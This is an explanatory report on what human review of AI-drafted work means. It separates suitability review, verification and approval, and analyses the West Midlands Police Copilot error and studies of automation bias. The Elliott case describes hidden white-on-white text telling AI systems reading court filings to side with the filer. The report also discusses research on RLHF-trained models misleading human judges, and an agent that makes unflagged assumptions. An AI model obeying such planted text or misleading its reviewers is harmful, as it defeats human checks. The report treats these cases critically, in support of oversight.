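# Review, verification and approval of work produced by AI

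## Three acts that are all called human review

Human review is the practice of having a person examine an artificial intelligence (AI) system's output before anyone relies on it. Organisations use it wherever AI systems draft what people used to draft themselves, such as case summaries, reports, recommendations, letters and computer code. An output made for use in someone's work is called a work product. The person with a duty to read, check or authorise it may be a caseworker, a lawyer or a manager in a private firm, and this report calls all of them officers. Engineers and policymakers often call this keeping a human in the loop, which means that a person must act before the AI output takes effect but doesn't specify what that person does.

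Researchers also leave the meaning of "human review" open. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 peer-reviewed studies on who answers for the output of large language models, the AI systems that generate text. It found that writers invoke the human in the loop without specifying what that person reviews, when, with what information and with what authority. Some public bodies, including the US state of Oregon, have written their own definitions. Elsewhere, policies and risk registers (lists of an organisation's risks and its measures against them) often use the term without defining it, and it can refer to any of three acts.

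The first is suitability review, which is a check on whether the work product suits its purpose. The officer reads it with its audience and scope in mind and judges whether it covers what the reader needs in a usable form. This requires little beyond the document and knowledge of the job.

Verification is checking whether the document's claims are true. The officer cannot do this from the document alone, and has to compare a claim with source evidence, such as the records, recordings, data or testimony it is supposed to rest on. Few officers have time to do this for every sentence, so they should start with the claims that would change the decision or cause harm if they were wrong.

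Approval is a formal decision, by someone with the authority to make it, that a particular version of the work may be used for a stated purpose or that an action may go ahead. The approver needs to know which version they are being asked to approve, what the earlier checks found, and the limits of their own authority.

### A licence, a file and a one-page summary

A hypothetical case shows how the acts differ. A licensing officer must decide whether a food business keeps its licence. An AI system has condensed the 30-page file to one page, which ends with a recommendation to suspend the licence.

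The page contains 12 factual claims. The decision depends on four of them: that the business failed three inspections, that three failures are the threshold for suspension, that all the inspections fell within the period the rule counts, and that the owner received a written warning. The other eight, such as the year the business opened and the number of tables, could be wrong without changing the decision. The first of the four is false. The file contains three inspection reports, but the business passed one of those inspections, so it has not reached the threshold.

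| Act | The officer's question | What the officer looks at | Record the act leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitability review | Does this page give a decision-maker what a suspension decision needs? | The summary, read against the requirements of such decisions | Comments, edits, or a note that the page is fit to go forward |
| Verification | Did the business fail three inspections? | The inspection reports in the file | The claim, the place in the file, and the result: two failures, one pass |
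| Approval | May the licensing authority suspend on the basis of this version? | The final version, the results of the checks, the officer's own powers | Name, date, version, and the action authorised |

An officer who only reads the summary will probably pass it. It is short and orderly, and its recommendation to suspend follows from the three failures it lists and the threshold of three. The officer may have carried out the suitability review well, but that review could not have caught the error, because the contradiction appears only in the inspection reports.

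Even if the business really had failed three times, and the officer had traced all 12 claims to the file and found them correct, the page could still be unfit for use. It might leave out the owner's reply to the inspectors, which the decision-maker has to weigh. Checking the claims would not reveal this omission, because verification starts from the claims that are present. An officer who knows what a suspension decision requires would notice it on a first reading.

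Approval can go wrong even when the other two acts were done correctly. Suppose the officer finds the miscount, changes three failures to two and replaces the recommended suspension with a warning. If a colleague then attaches the original page to the outgoing letter, the owner still receives a suspension. Approval also goes wrong if the officer signs a suspension that only a committee has the power to order.

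The opposite case is more worrying. An officer with full authority signs the correct version, on the correct form, without opening the file. The approval is formally valid, but it suspends a business for an inspection failure that never happened.

### The same distinction in quality management

Quality management, the discipline of making products and services meet requirements, had separate words for these acts before AI systems began drafting case summaries. ISO 9000, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets out its basic vocabulary. The *Review* entry in the online glossary of the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA) quotes the 2015 definition of review: "Determination of the suitability, adequacy or effectiveness of an object to achieve established objectives". The examples include management review, design review and peer review. The US National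 Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) quotes the same edition's definition of verification: "Confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled".

The 2015 definition of verification requires objective evidence, but the definition of review does not, so a person can complete a review by judging whether a thing serves its objectives. ISO's review is also broader than suitability review because it covers adequacy and effectiveness and may cover efficiency. These definitions may have changed, since ISO's *Quality management* (2026), the fifth edition of ISO 9000, replaced the 2015 text in May 2026 and modified some of its definitions.

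ISO's third term, validation, is easy to confuse with suitability review because both concern the intended use. The difference, according to NIST's *validation* entry, is again that validation requires objective evidence. To validate AI summaries for licensing work, someone would have to show, perhaps by a trial, that the summaries meet the requirements of that work. An officer's opinion that a page reads well for its purpose is useful but does not count as validation.

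The definition closest to the licensing officer's task comes from ISS, Serbia's national standards body. It defines *verification* as the confirmation of a claim, using historical data and information, to determine whether the claim is materially correct. For events that have already occurred, ISS calls this "confirmation of truthfulness". The number of failed inspections is a claim about such events.

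None of these definitions covers permission to act. Design control is a better guide to that. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Design and development review, verification and validation* requires designers to carry out all three activities and keep records of each. The agency's *Design and development inputs/outputs* separately requires approval before release, and it requires design outputs to be in a form that can be verified against the inputs. That last rule also works well for AI summaries. If the licensing summary gives no page references, the officer has to search 30 pages to check each claim, and is less likely to do it.

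Conformity assessment, the work of showing that a product or service meets specified requirements, arranges these acts in a sequence. The vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000 (2020) groups its terms under selection and determination, then review, decision and attestation, then surveillance. A draft ISO/IEC standard on assessment schemes follows the same sequence. Determination means finding out the facts, such as by testing or inspecting, and attestation means issuing a statement based on the decision. In the licensing case, the officer would open the inspection reports and count the failures (determination), consider whether that check was adequate and what it showed (review), conclude that the business has not reached the threshold (decision), and sign a statement saying so (attestation).

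The meaning of "review" has changed. IEC's *review* (2013), which the International Electrotechnical Commission took from the 2004 edition of the standard, defines it as a review of the checks and their results. Review in this sense comes after the fact-finding, which conformity assessment calls determination. An officer who reads an AI summary, opens nothing else and signs has skipped determination and so has nothing to review. Even specialists have used "review" for two jobs, which is a good reason to add "suitability" when that is the job meant.

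### Two other ways of dividing it

In *If your AI risk register says ‘human review’, send it back*, Hopkins, a UK public-sector practitioner with a background in investigations and operational risk, starts from failures. He separates what reviewers can see, what they can verify, and whether the organisation goes on to use the version they approved. He illustrates each with a court case.

In Elliott v New York Bariatric Group, a man representing himself hid tiny white text on a white background in his filings. Most of it told any AI system reading them to agree with him. The trick had no effect because the Connecticut court was not using AI to decide the matter, but a judge and a computer program could have taken different information from the same file. In Arbuckle v Tanner, AI-generated court transcripts carried the name, registration number and signature of a real transcriber who had neither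 transcribed nor certified them. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies and contacted the transcriber. In JMOR Properties v Artist Alley Townhomes, a Florida lawyer told an appeal court that he had found fabricated authorities in an AI-generated draft, removed them and prepared a corrected document. The court still received the uncorrected draft.

Arbuckle is a case of verification done properly, and JMOR is a case of approval becoming separated from the thing approved. Elliott matches none of the three acts. If the owner's letter in the licensing file contained white text directed at an AI system, the officer could read the printed letter carefully and never learn why the summary turned out as it did. Visibility is best treated as a condition for both suitability review and verification, since a person can see something without judging it. Hopkins's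 account does not cover suitability. A page can be wholly visible, accurate in every claim and under strict version control, and still omit the owner's reply. His three cases also cannot show how often any of these failures occurs, because an experienced practitioner picked them for an opinion article.

The LAAF (Layered Accountability Architecture Framework) review by Chaturvedi and colleagues draws a different distinction, between ceremonial review, which is formal sign-off, and substantive review, in which the reviewer actively questions the evidence, the uncertainty and the reasoning. The paper lists ceremonial sign-off as a way oversight fails, alongside automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. According to the literature it surveys, review turns into sign-off when reviewers have too much to do or when the output is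 fluent enough. To resist this, reviewers need the evidence itself, information about uncertainty, citations to the retrieved sources and clear criteria. The paper adds that researchers have mostly tested oversight in simulated conditions, so the warning is plausible but rests on little observation of reviewers at work.

"Ceremonial" and "substantive" describe how seriously someone performed an act, not which act it was, and any of the three can be ceremonial. Some conscientious work also fits neither term. The licensing officer might spend 40 minutes reordering the summary, cutting jargon and querying the tone of the recommendation, but never open the inspection reports. Few people would call that ceremonial, yet it is not substantive by the LAAF standard, because the officer questioned no evidence. Chaturvedi and colleagues propose review time as one indicator for this layer of oversight,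 and on that measure alone the review would look excellent. The business would still lose its licence over a failure that did not occur. A manager who learned only that the review was "insufficiently substantive" might ask for more care and get more editing instead of a check of the evidence.

### Whether separating the acts only adds paperwork

A sceptic will object that competent reviewers do all three at once. An experienced licensing officer reads the summary with the file open, notices that one of the inspections was a pass, corrects the number and signs. To the sceptic, splitting this into separate acts seems artificial and could turn a sensible habit into a set of forms.

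One person can perform all three acts in a single sitting, in any order that works, and a careful read is enough for a short internal note with no consequential claims. Extra forms can also do harm. Chaturvedi and colleagues call documentation the cheapest accountability mechanism and the easiest to mistake for accountability. An organisation that simply replaced one tick-box with three would be adding more review for show.

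But the sceptic's argument depends on the officer having the file open. If the same officer has only the summary, or has the file but ten minutes to clear twenty cases, he or she will still review suitability but will no longer verify the summary, and the signature at the bottom of the page will look the same. The JMOR lawyer, by his own account, found the false authorities, but his correction did not carry through to the document that went to court, and reading more skilfully would not have fixed that. In many organisations, the acts also fall to different people. A junior officer prepares the summary and a senior one signs it, and each can assume that the other looked at the inspection reports.

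Separating the three acts therefore matters most for deciding who needs which materials and for leaving a record that someone else can test. The record can be short. For the licensing summary, it would need no entries for the eight minor claims and one line for each of the four consequential ones, giving the place in the file and the result, plus a version number beside the signature.

Checking still takes time. Hopkins gives the example of a tool that saves ten minutes of drafting, after which an experienced member of staff spends fifteen minutes checking sources, correcting errors and making sure the right version goes out. In his view the work has moved from drafting to checking, and the trade may still be sensible if the organisation can see it. Chaturvedi and colleagues treat the conflict as structural, since thorough review reduces the efficiency that justified using the AI system.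 If each of the four look-ups took two minutes, the licensing officer would spend eight minutes on a summary. An office handling 200 such summaries a month would need about 27 hours of staff time for verification, all of it from people who know how to read an inspection report.

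## A police report that was approved but not verified

The licensing case is hypothetical, but a similar case occurred in Birmingham in autumn 2025. West Midlands Police gave a council safety group a written report about visiting football supporters. The most senior level of the force had apparently approved the report, yet it contained at least eight inaccuracies, including a reference to a football match that never took place. Someone at the force had got that reference from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that can search the web.

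Two official inquiries have reconstructed what happened. Sir Andy Cooke, then head of the inspectorate that examines police forces in England and Wales, wrote to the Home Secretary in January 2026 in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026). He drew on about 200 documents, 20 interviews and recordings of the key meetings, and called his views preliminary. In February, the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee published *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), which used further evidence, some of it confidential.

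### The advice came before the report

Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli club, were due to play Aston Villa on 6 November 2025. Birmingham City Council convened a safety advisory group, a panel of local bodies that advises on event safety. The police had intelligence of local tension and expected protests, but at first planned for away fans to attend. They changed their position after meeting Dutch police commanders online on 1 October and reading official Dutch reports. The commanders had policed Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024, when there was significant disorder.

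On 7 October the force's silver commander, who was responsible for the operational plan, briefed the advisory group orally. Cooke was satisfied that this briefing was not materially inaccurate, apart from a remark by another police attendee about the number of burning Palestinian flags. Two days later, according to the Home Affairs Committee, the group's chair asked for a "slightly more clear rationale" for excluding away fans. The gold commander, who set the strategy, replied on 10 October with a letter that contained inaccurate statements about Amsterdam.

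On 16 October other officers gave a second oral briefing, which did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies. The group confirmed its advice that Maccabi fans should receive no tickets, and the chair wrote to Aston Villa later that day.

The advice drew heavy public criticism, and the chair asked the force to set out the information and intelligence behind its risk assessment. The silver commander then wrote the report. The group met again on 24 October to consider it, and the chair called it the basis for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The ban was still in force on the day of the match.

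### Eight errors and the records that contradicted them

Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report and makes clear that there were others. He does not say which check would have exposed each one, but this is fairly easy to work out from the records he cites.

| Statement in the police report | What Cooke found | Where a check could have started |
|---|---|---|
| Maccabi's most recent UK match was against West Ham on 9 November 2023 | There was no such match | A published list of fixtures |
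| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | The force's records put the number at about 2,000; Dutch commanders told inspectors 1,200 | The force's own records |
| Over 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli Defence Forces | The author had merged several sources and stated the result as fact | The separate sources |
| About 500–600 fans apparently targeted Muslim communities on purpose | Fans had targeted individuals, not residential communities | The Dutch police |
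| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | The Dutch police described one flag; official reports recorded three incidents involving flags | Official Dutch reports |
| They committed serious assaults on Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentioned an assault on one driver; people had also damaged other taxis | Official Dutch reports |
| They threw innocent members of the public into the river | A pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown one Maccabi fan into a canal | Official Dutch reports that the force had assessed |
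| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer had lost some hearing | Official Dutch reports that the force said it had assessed |

The number of Dutch officers would have been especially easy to check. The force had a record of about 2,000, and the gold commander had used that figure in the letter of 10 October. Two weeks later, the chair who had received that letter was sent a report that gave the number as 5,000. Comparing the two documents would have revealed the discrepancy. The Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that when they mentioned 5,000 officers to the force, they were referring to the number they understood had been used in Paris for a match involving Israel's national team. Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, later called the figure a "professional assumption", according to the Home Affairs Committee.

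Changing 5,000 to 2,000 would have made the report match the force's records, but the number would still have been wrong if the Dutch figure of 1,200 is correct. The records were also not enough to establish what the Dutch commanders had said on 1 October, because nobody recorded the meeting and the officer who attended disposed of his handwritten notes after turning them into an email. The report's author could still have asked the Dutch police to confirm the number.

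The canal claim is worse because it presented a victim's side as the attackers. The force had the official Dutch reports and had assessed them during its planning, but it needed someone to compare the finished sentence with them.

Some of the other claims would have taken more judgement to check. There was evidence that Maccabi fans had targeted Muslims and pro-Palestinians, so a hurried checker might have passed the claim about "Muslim communities". The mistake was to generalise from individuals in the city centre to whole communities. Cooke also had weeks and a team of inspectors, while the silver commander had about a week, but looking up a fixture or rereading the force's own letter takes minutes.

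The Home Affairs Committee found a misleading claim that is not among Cooke's eight. The police report described "great concern" among community groups, "including Jewish communities". Before the decision, the force had consulted the Community Security Trust, a Jewish security charity, but not local Jewish representatives. The force already had a reason to doubt its wording, because, as Cooke notes, a representative of the trust had warned it that he did not speak for the local community.

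### What happened to each of the three acts

The chair had said that the information in the report had to be "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". In a suitability review, the report might have looked like an improvement on the oral briefings because it gave the group much more detail. But a careful reader could have found two problems without checking any facts. The report contained sensitive intelligence that the force should have redacted before giving it to the group, and someone later leaked it to the media. The force's evidence to the group also focused on the danger from Maccabi fans and said much less about the danger to them, although the police had intelligence that some people in Birmingham were threatening to arm themselves.

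The force had a dedicated intelligence structure, but Cooke found that some material in the report had not passed through it. The intelligence bronze commander, the officer responsible for intelligence in the operation, took no part in preparing the report. Cooke concluded that the force "didn't properly validate all the material it subsequently relied on". He seems to use "validate" in its everyday sense of checking whether information is sound, which is closer to verification than to validation as ISO defines it.

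Cooke writes that the silver commander appears to have repeated the inaccurate statements "with approval from the most senior level of the force". Neither inquiry explains what the approver read or asked, or whether anyone told them that some material had bypassed the intelligence structure. The approver may have read the report carefully, but approval did not make up for the missing checks.

Other people then relied on the document. One officer told Cooke's inspectors that the force had based its key media messages on it. The Home Affairs Committee thought the advisory group had also not challenged the evidence enough. The committee accepted that members would not want to second-guess a partner organisation, but pointed out that the events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record.

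The police and crime commissioner, the elected official who holds the force to account, had read some of that record. On 1 December 2025 he told the committee he was satisfied with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence, though his inquiries were continuing. He accepted that assurance even though, in the same session, he quoted at length from a Dutch inspectorate's report that contradicted the force's account.

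### How much of this was Copilot's doing

The official inquiries describe Copilot as a source of information for a report that the silver commander prepared, and the group had given its advice eight days before it considered the report. The inquiries therefore do not support the account in the OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology*, in which the force used Copilot to draft the report and the report led to the ban. That account comes close to blaming the ban on football fans on a match that an AI system invented. It is an entry in a monitor of AI incidents and carries an "AI generated" label and a warning that it does not represent the OECD's official views.

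Cooke attributes only the West Ham match to Copilot. One interviewee from the force told his inspectors that the match came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination", meaning false information that an AI system presents as fact. Neither Cooke nor the committee says the match appeared in anything the advisory group received before 16 October.

The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence indicating that some of the key claims about the disorder in Amsterdam came from a Copilot query. It also understood that some of the questionable information in the letter of 10 October came from an AI search. The letter reached the chair six days before the group gave its advice, so the timing of the later report does not rule out an earlier influence from AI. The committee does not identify which claims came from Copilot or publish the query, so outsiders cannot check how much of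 the letter depended on it.

Cooke considered confirmation bias the larger problem. This is the tendency to seek out evidence for what one already believes and give it more weight. He found that it influenced the content and strength of the assessments the police gave the advisory group. The errors he lists fit that finding. Seven of the eight concern Amsterdam or the fans who went there, and all seven make the disorder or the fans look worse. Ordinary slips would probably have made them look better in some cases. The errors support his finding only moderately, though, because he published a selection of them and not a full count.

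The committee agreed about confirmation bias and added that "evidence was selected partially in order to justify the ban". Cooke, however, found no evidence that antisemitism, political interference or malign intent had influenced individual officers, and he attributed the imbalance in the force's communications to carelessness.

Copilot and confirmation bias may also have reinforced each other. An officer who already believes a group of fans is dangerous may ask a search tool for examples of trouble. He may also be less inclined to doubt a false claim that agrees with him, whether it comes from Copilot or from a colleague. Neither inquiry showed that this happened here.

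The advisory group might have given the same advice on accurate information. Cooke found that the force had also based its assessment on the potential for wide-ranging protests. The Dutch police confirmed telling West Midlands Police that they would never want Maccabi playing in Amsterdam again, although they told the committee that this was because of the behaviour of locals as well as fans. An accurate account would still have included that warning. But the committee describes the force's assessment of Amsterdam as the "tipping point" for the ban, so the exaggerations concerned an important part of the case for it.

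### The denials to Parliament

On 1 December 2025 the Home Affairs Committee asked Guildford about the West Ham match. He blamed "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January 2026 he told the committee that the force did not use AI and that the match had come from a Google search. He said he had a note on the subject and that the force had "got to the bottom of" it. Six days later he wrote to correct this, saying that the match had come from Copilot and that he had honestly believed his earlier answer, which was based on advice.

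The committee accepted that he had not misled it intentionally. Further evidence suggested that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that nobody had initially told him about it. But people within the force had disclosed it by 6 January, and the committee criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" in not finding out before he gave evidence a second time. He had a specific question to answer and more than a month to trace the source, but he passed on an explanation from others, much as the force had passed on claims about Amsterdam.

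The Independent's *Home Secretary says she has no confidence in police boss* reports that on 14 January Shabana Mahmood told MPs she no longer had confidence in Chief Constable Guildford, and cited his denial about AI among her reasons. He has since retired.

### The investigations since then

The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates serious complaints against the police in England and Wales, has told Guildford, three officers and a staff member that it is investigating their conduct. The allegations are that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings, that a senior officer compiled the report without ensuring that it was accurate, and that Guildford failed to ensure due diligence. When the IOPC published an update on 26 August 2026, it had reached no findings and had not decided whether anyone had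 a case to answer.

The IOPC also says the 24 October briefing "underpinned" the decision to ban the fans. That makes sense if the decision includes the group's fresh consideration on that date, but it cannot be true of the advice given on 16 October.

The inspectorate's final report, published in September 2026, repeats the Copilot finding and calls on chief constables to apply robust quality checks to AI-assisted intelligence products and risk assessments, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). It also recommends new guidance telling members of safety advisory groups to declare their use of AI tools and always have a person verify AI-generated material. The force has barred AI from similar intelligence work.

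These measures could have kept the error about the West Ham match out of the report if the person who ran the Copilot search had declared it or obeyed a ban. They would not have covered the claim about 5,000 Dutch officers, which the chief constable attributed to a professional assumption. To catch both errors, the force would have had to check important claims regardless of their source.

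## Why readers accept a well-written summary without checking it

Several people could have checked the West Midlands report but did not, and readers elsewhere behave similarly. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation in which Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the doctors could edit any draft before sending it. On average, they missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor addressed all four. Afterwards, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 70% that they were accurate.

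The doctors all came from one hospital system and all read AI drafts, so the simulation can't show whether they would have caught the same errors in a colleague's draft. In daily practice, clinicians also often reject or edit AI drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the records of 75 health professionals in New York City and found that they used only 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in other real-world pilots nearly always had to edit a draft before sending it.

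A doctor can reject a draft for its length or tone without opening the patient's record. This is suitability review, and a strict reviewer can still miss a wrong date or test result. Accepting such errors is usually called automation bias, but the term doesn't explain why people do it. There are several possible explanations, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

### Polish is a better guide to a colleague's work than to a model's

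When a colleague hands over a clear, well-argued analysis, its clarity is some evidence that the conclusion is sound. Someone who can explain in order what three inspectors found has probably read their reports, because people who haven't are often vague or muddled.

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that readers can't infer from how well a language model writes that its content is right. The model writes coherent, compelling prose whether or not the content is right, and nobody can remove that fluency without removing what makes the model useful. Older AI tools gave a risk score or a flag, which a reader would expect to evaluate. A model's summary looks like a message from a colleague, so the reader judges it as one. Relins and Birks conclude that the summary's persuasive qualities are "structurally independent of, and may be inversely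 related to, its reliability".

Relins and Birks rely on Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) for the inverse relation between persuasiveness and accuracy. That study tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people. Where training and prompting made the models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate. The study is large, but its models had been pushed towards persuasion, which an office asking for a neutral summary doesn't do. The finding shows that more persuasive text can be less accurate, but it doesn't show that the smoothest summary is likely to be the worst. The paper by Relins and Birks is also a preprint that has not yet passed peer review.

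Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can tell from a model's words alone whether its answer is correct. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answer and, in most cases, an explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. Most participants had little specialist knowledge of the harder subjects, and those who received trivia questions were told not to look anything up.

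In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. The researchers worked out how likely a participant was to rate a correct answer higher than an incorrect one. Guessing would score 50% and perfect judgement 100%. The participants scored between 59% and 60%, while the models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see, scored between 75% and 78%. The explanations may therefore have given participants a little information about which answers were correct, which counts slightly against the claim that persuasiveness and reliability are independent. Some of the participants' advantage over guessing could also have come from what they already knew.

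The second experiment, with 179 people, compared long explanations, short explanations, and a version that gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. For one of the models, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. People had more confidence in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones. The Bayes factor was 25, meaning the data were 25 times as likely if length made a difference as if it did not. But the long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People scored 54% on this with long explanations and 57% with none.

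These were exam and trivia questions, and the models are now old. A licensing officer also knows more about inspections than most of these volunteers knew about physics or law. But an officer who reads only the summary has the same difficulty as the volunteers, because neither has anything to check the text against.

Giving reasons with a recommendation doesn't solve this. Relins and Birks cite Turpin and colleagues (2023), who showed that a model's step-by-step explanation often doesn't reflect the factors that determined its output. Convincing reasons show an officer that the recommendation can be defended, but they may not show how the model arrived at it.

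Training might make errors even more convincing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce outputs that people would rate highly, so a model can score well with a wrong answer that seems right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, typically gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. RLHF did not make the model better at the tasks, but it raised the rate at which people approved wrong answers by 24.1% for questions about a story and 18.3% for programming problems.

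That result now looks much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the experiment's code cut the stories short, so in about 86–88% of cases the model did not receive enough of the story to work out the answer. The reward model, a program that stood in for human raters during training, received none of the story and could only reward arguments that sounded right. After Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

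They reran only one of the original settings and did not repeat the tests with human judges. They still think the risk is plausible. So Wen and colleagues may well have measured correctly how people reacted to those particular models, but their experiment is poor evidence about what ordinary training does. It does suggest that a model without the evidence it needed could still learn to argue persuasively, which matters to an office with incomplete files.

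Some readers have begun to distrust polished writing. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes research in which peer reviewers often judged AI-assisted papers more polished but less substantive, and found them less credible when they suspected AI use. But the reviewers were often wrong about which papers had involved AI. Readers who judge a text by its smooth style, whether they trust or distrust it, have not checked its content.

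### Omissions leave nothing to notice

An omitted fact, such as the owner's reply in the licensing case, leaves the reader nothing to look up, and the page may even be clearer without it. Relins and Birks point out that an output can mislead by omitting or overemphasising evidence, even when no single element is wrong.

*Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes a task similar to writing a case summary, in which researchers had an AI model review a set of papers. The result seemed competent at first, but one version omitted eleven of the papers. The writing was also so vague that readers could hardly trace its evidence to the original texts. The researchers could notice the omission because they knew which papers they had assigned, but someone who received only the finished review would have had no list to compare it with. This is one team's account of its own attempts, so it shows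 that such omissions happen but not how often.

Assumptions can go unnoticed in the same way. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use Magentic-UI, a system in which an AI agent carries out tasks in a web browser while a person supervises. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, although prices for residents might have been different. Only two participants noticed, one because the system raised the question and the other because they happened to be watching at the time. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those participants realised. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer.

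A participant in a later study by the same team said they were trusting the agent to make a complete search, but could "only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

A summary can also mislead readers about how much people disagree. *First Impressions* (2026) cites research in which AI summaries of social media discussions led people to think that polarised threads were balanced. If a licensing summary similarly understated a disagreement between two inspectors about a kitchen, the officer would have no reason to ask which inspector was right.

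### A run of correct outputs makes checking seem pointless

An officer who checks summaries and keeps finding them accurate reasonably concludes that checking seldom turns up an error. Suppose the licensing office handles 200 summaries a month and four contain a serious error. An officer who checks them all will find no serious error in 196 of them, and few people would stay equally attentive for long.

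In *The AI Trapdoor Lying in Wait for Workers*, Stanley (2025) argues that language models seem very smart and are wrong just rarely enough to lull people into complacency, especially people with little experience of their limits. He is discussing police officers who use AI to draft reports from body-camera audio. Stanley writes for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which opposes the practice.

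This is plausible, but he offers no experiment to support it. A proper test would vary how many correct outputs people see before the first wrong one. The existing studies of missed errors had a different purpose, and they contained far more errors than most offices would tolerate. Four of the 18 drafts in Biro's simulation were faulty, as were half the outputs in the last of the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. People missed many of these errors, even though errors that frequent ought to keep a reader alert. Readers at work, who may go weeks without seeing an error, could easily do worse, but these studies don't show how much worse.

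A survey of 319 knowledge workers gives Stanley some indirect support. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues collected 936 examples of the workers' AI use for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025). According to THE Journal's *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025), workers with more confidence in AI tended to apply less critical thinking to its output, while those with more confidence in their own skills did more to verify and refine it.

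The workers described their own thinking, and people may not recall skipping a check that never occurred to them. The direction of causation is also uncertain. Good results may have made some workers more confident and less careful, as Stanley would expect. But confident users may also give the AI easier work, in which case checking less would be reasonable.

### The reader pays for the check and someone else pays for the error

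Checking a summary takes the reader's time immediately. If the reader doesn't check and the summary is wrong, the harm usually comes later and falls on someone else, such as the owner of a business that loses its licence, and the reader may never hear about it.

Stanley describes Policy Chat, a product from the police technology supplier Axon that answers officers' questions about their department's policy manual. Axon advertises policy guidance in seconds, but it also tells users always to verify the answer with the official policy source. An officer who follows that advice still has to read the policy, which takes the time that Policy Chat was supposed to save. Stanley expects the average person to skip this on a busy day, and thinks employers may come to expect a pace of work that leaves no time for it.

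He argues that when something goes wrong, the worker who didn't check gets the blame. So the reader may bear some of the consequences of an error, for example when a defence lawyer questions an officer about a false statement in a report. But that prospect is remote and uncertain when the officer has a draft on the screen and another call waiting.

Checking AI drafts can add to the work of health care staff. In the New York study, the system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response, which gave staff more to review. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) quotes a warning that doctors could end up "playing AI janitor and fixing mistakes". The same researchers found that adapting the AI to how individual doctors communicate improved accuracy by 33% and reduced editing by 26%. Each draft would then be quicker to correct,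 but it would also sound more like the doctor, and it isn't clear that doctors would check such drafts as carefully.

Some people skip a check even after seeing a reason to make one. During the aquarium task, one participant noticed that the agent was not on the official website and felt that this defeated the point, but then said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

### Each reader thinks that someone else has looked

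When several people read a document in turn, as happened with the West Midlands report, each may have a sensible reason to leave checking the evidence to someone better placed, so nobody checks it.

The evidence for this explanation comes mainly from cases like this one, because participants in the experiments on missed errors made their judgements individually. Researchers could test the explanation by telling half the readers that a colleague had already verified the page and seeing whether that half found fewer errors than the rest.

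An officer might also assume that the department tested an AI product thoroughly before buying it. Relins and Birks argue that there is no established method for testing a general-purpose model for a particular job. They add that the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, said in 2024 that evaluations could not provide confident assurance that a system is safe. Axon tells its customers that officers are responsible for the final decisions, so an officer may be relying on a test that the supplier expects the officer to carry out.

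### What is known about summaries in particular

Few of these experiments used summaries. The doctors in Biro's study read replies to patients, Steyvers and colleagues used answers to questions, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied the results of web tasks. Lee and colleagues asked about AI use at work in general. It is fair to apply their findings to a case summary when the reader has a similar problem, such as judging a claim from the text alone, but the percentages should not be applied to other tasks.

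Most of the more direct evidence on summaries is about whether people open the sources. *First Impressions* cites a finding that people who see an AI summary of search results are less likely to click on the links. *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026) had 30 people use a social science search engine with and without AI summaries. They clicked on slightly fewer results when they had summaries, but rarely expanded the summaries to read them in full. The main tests showed no statistically significant differences in workload, usefulness, satisfaction or confidence.

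Clicks are also a rough measure of checking. Someone who clicks less may have found the right paper sooner, and a person searching the web has no duty to verify anything. *LLM or Human?* raises a concern closer to an officer's work, that readers could take overstated results in a summary as accurate. But the research behind that concern compared AI summaries with the original texts and did not measure whether readers trusted the summaries. A closer test would give officers case summaries with known errors, along with access to the case files, and count how often they opened the files.

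### What changes readers' behaviour

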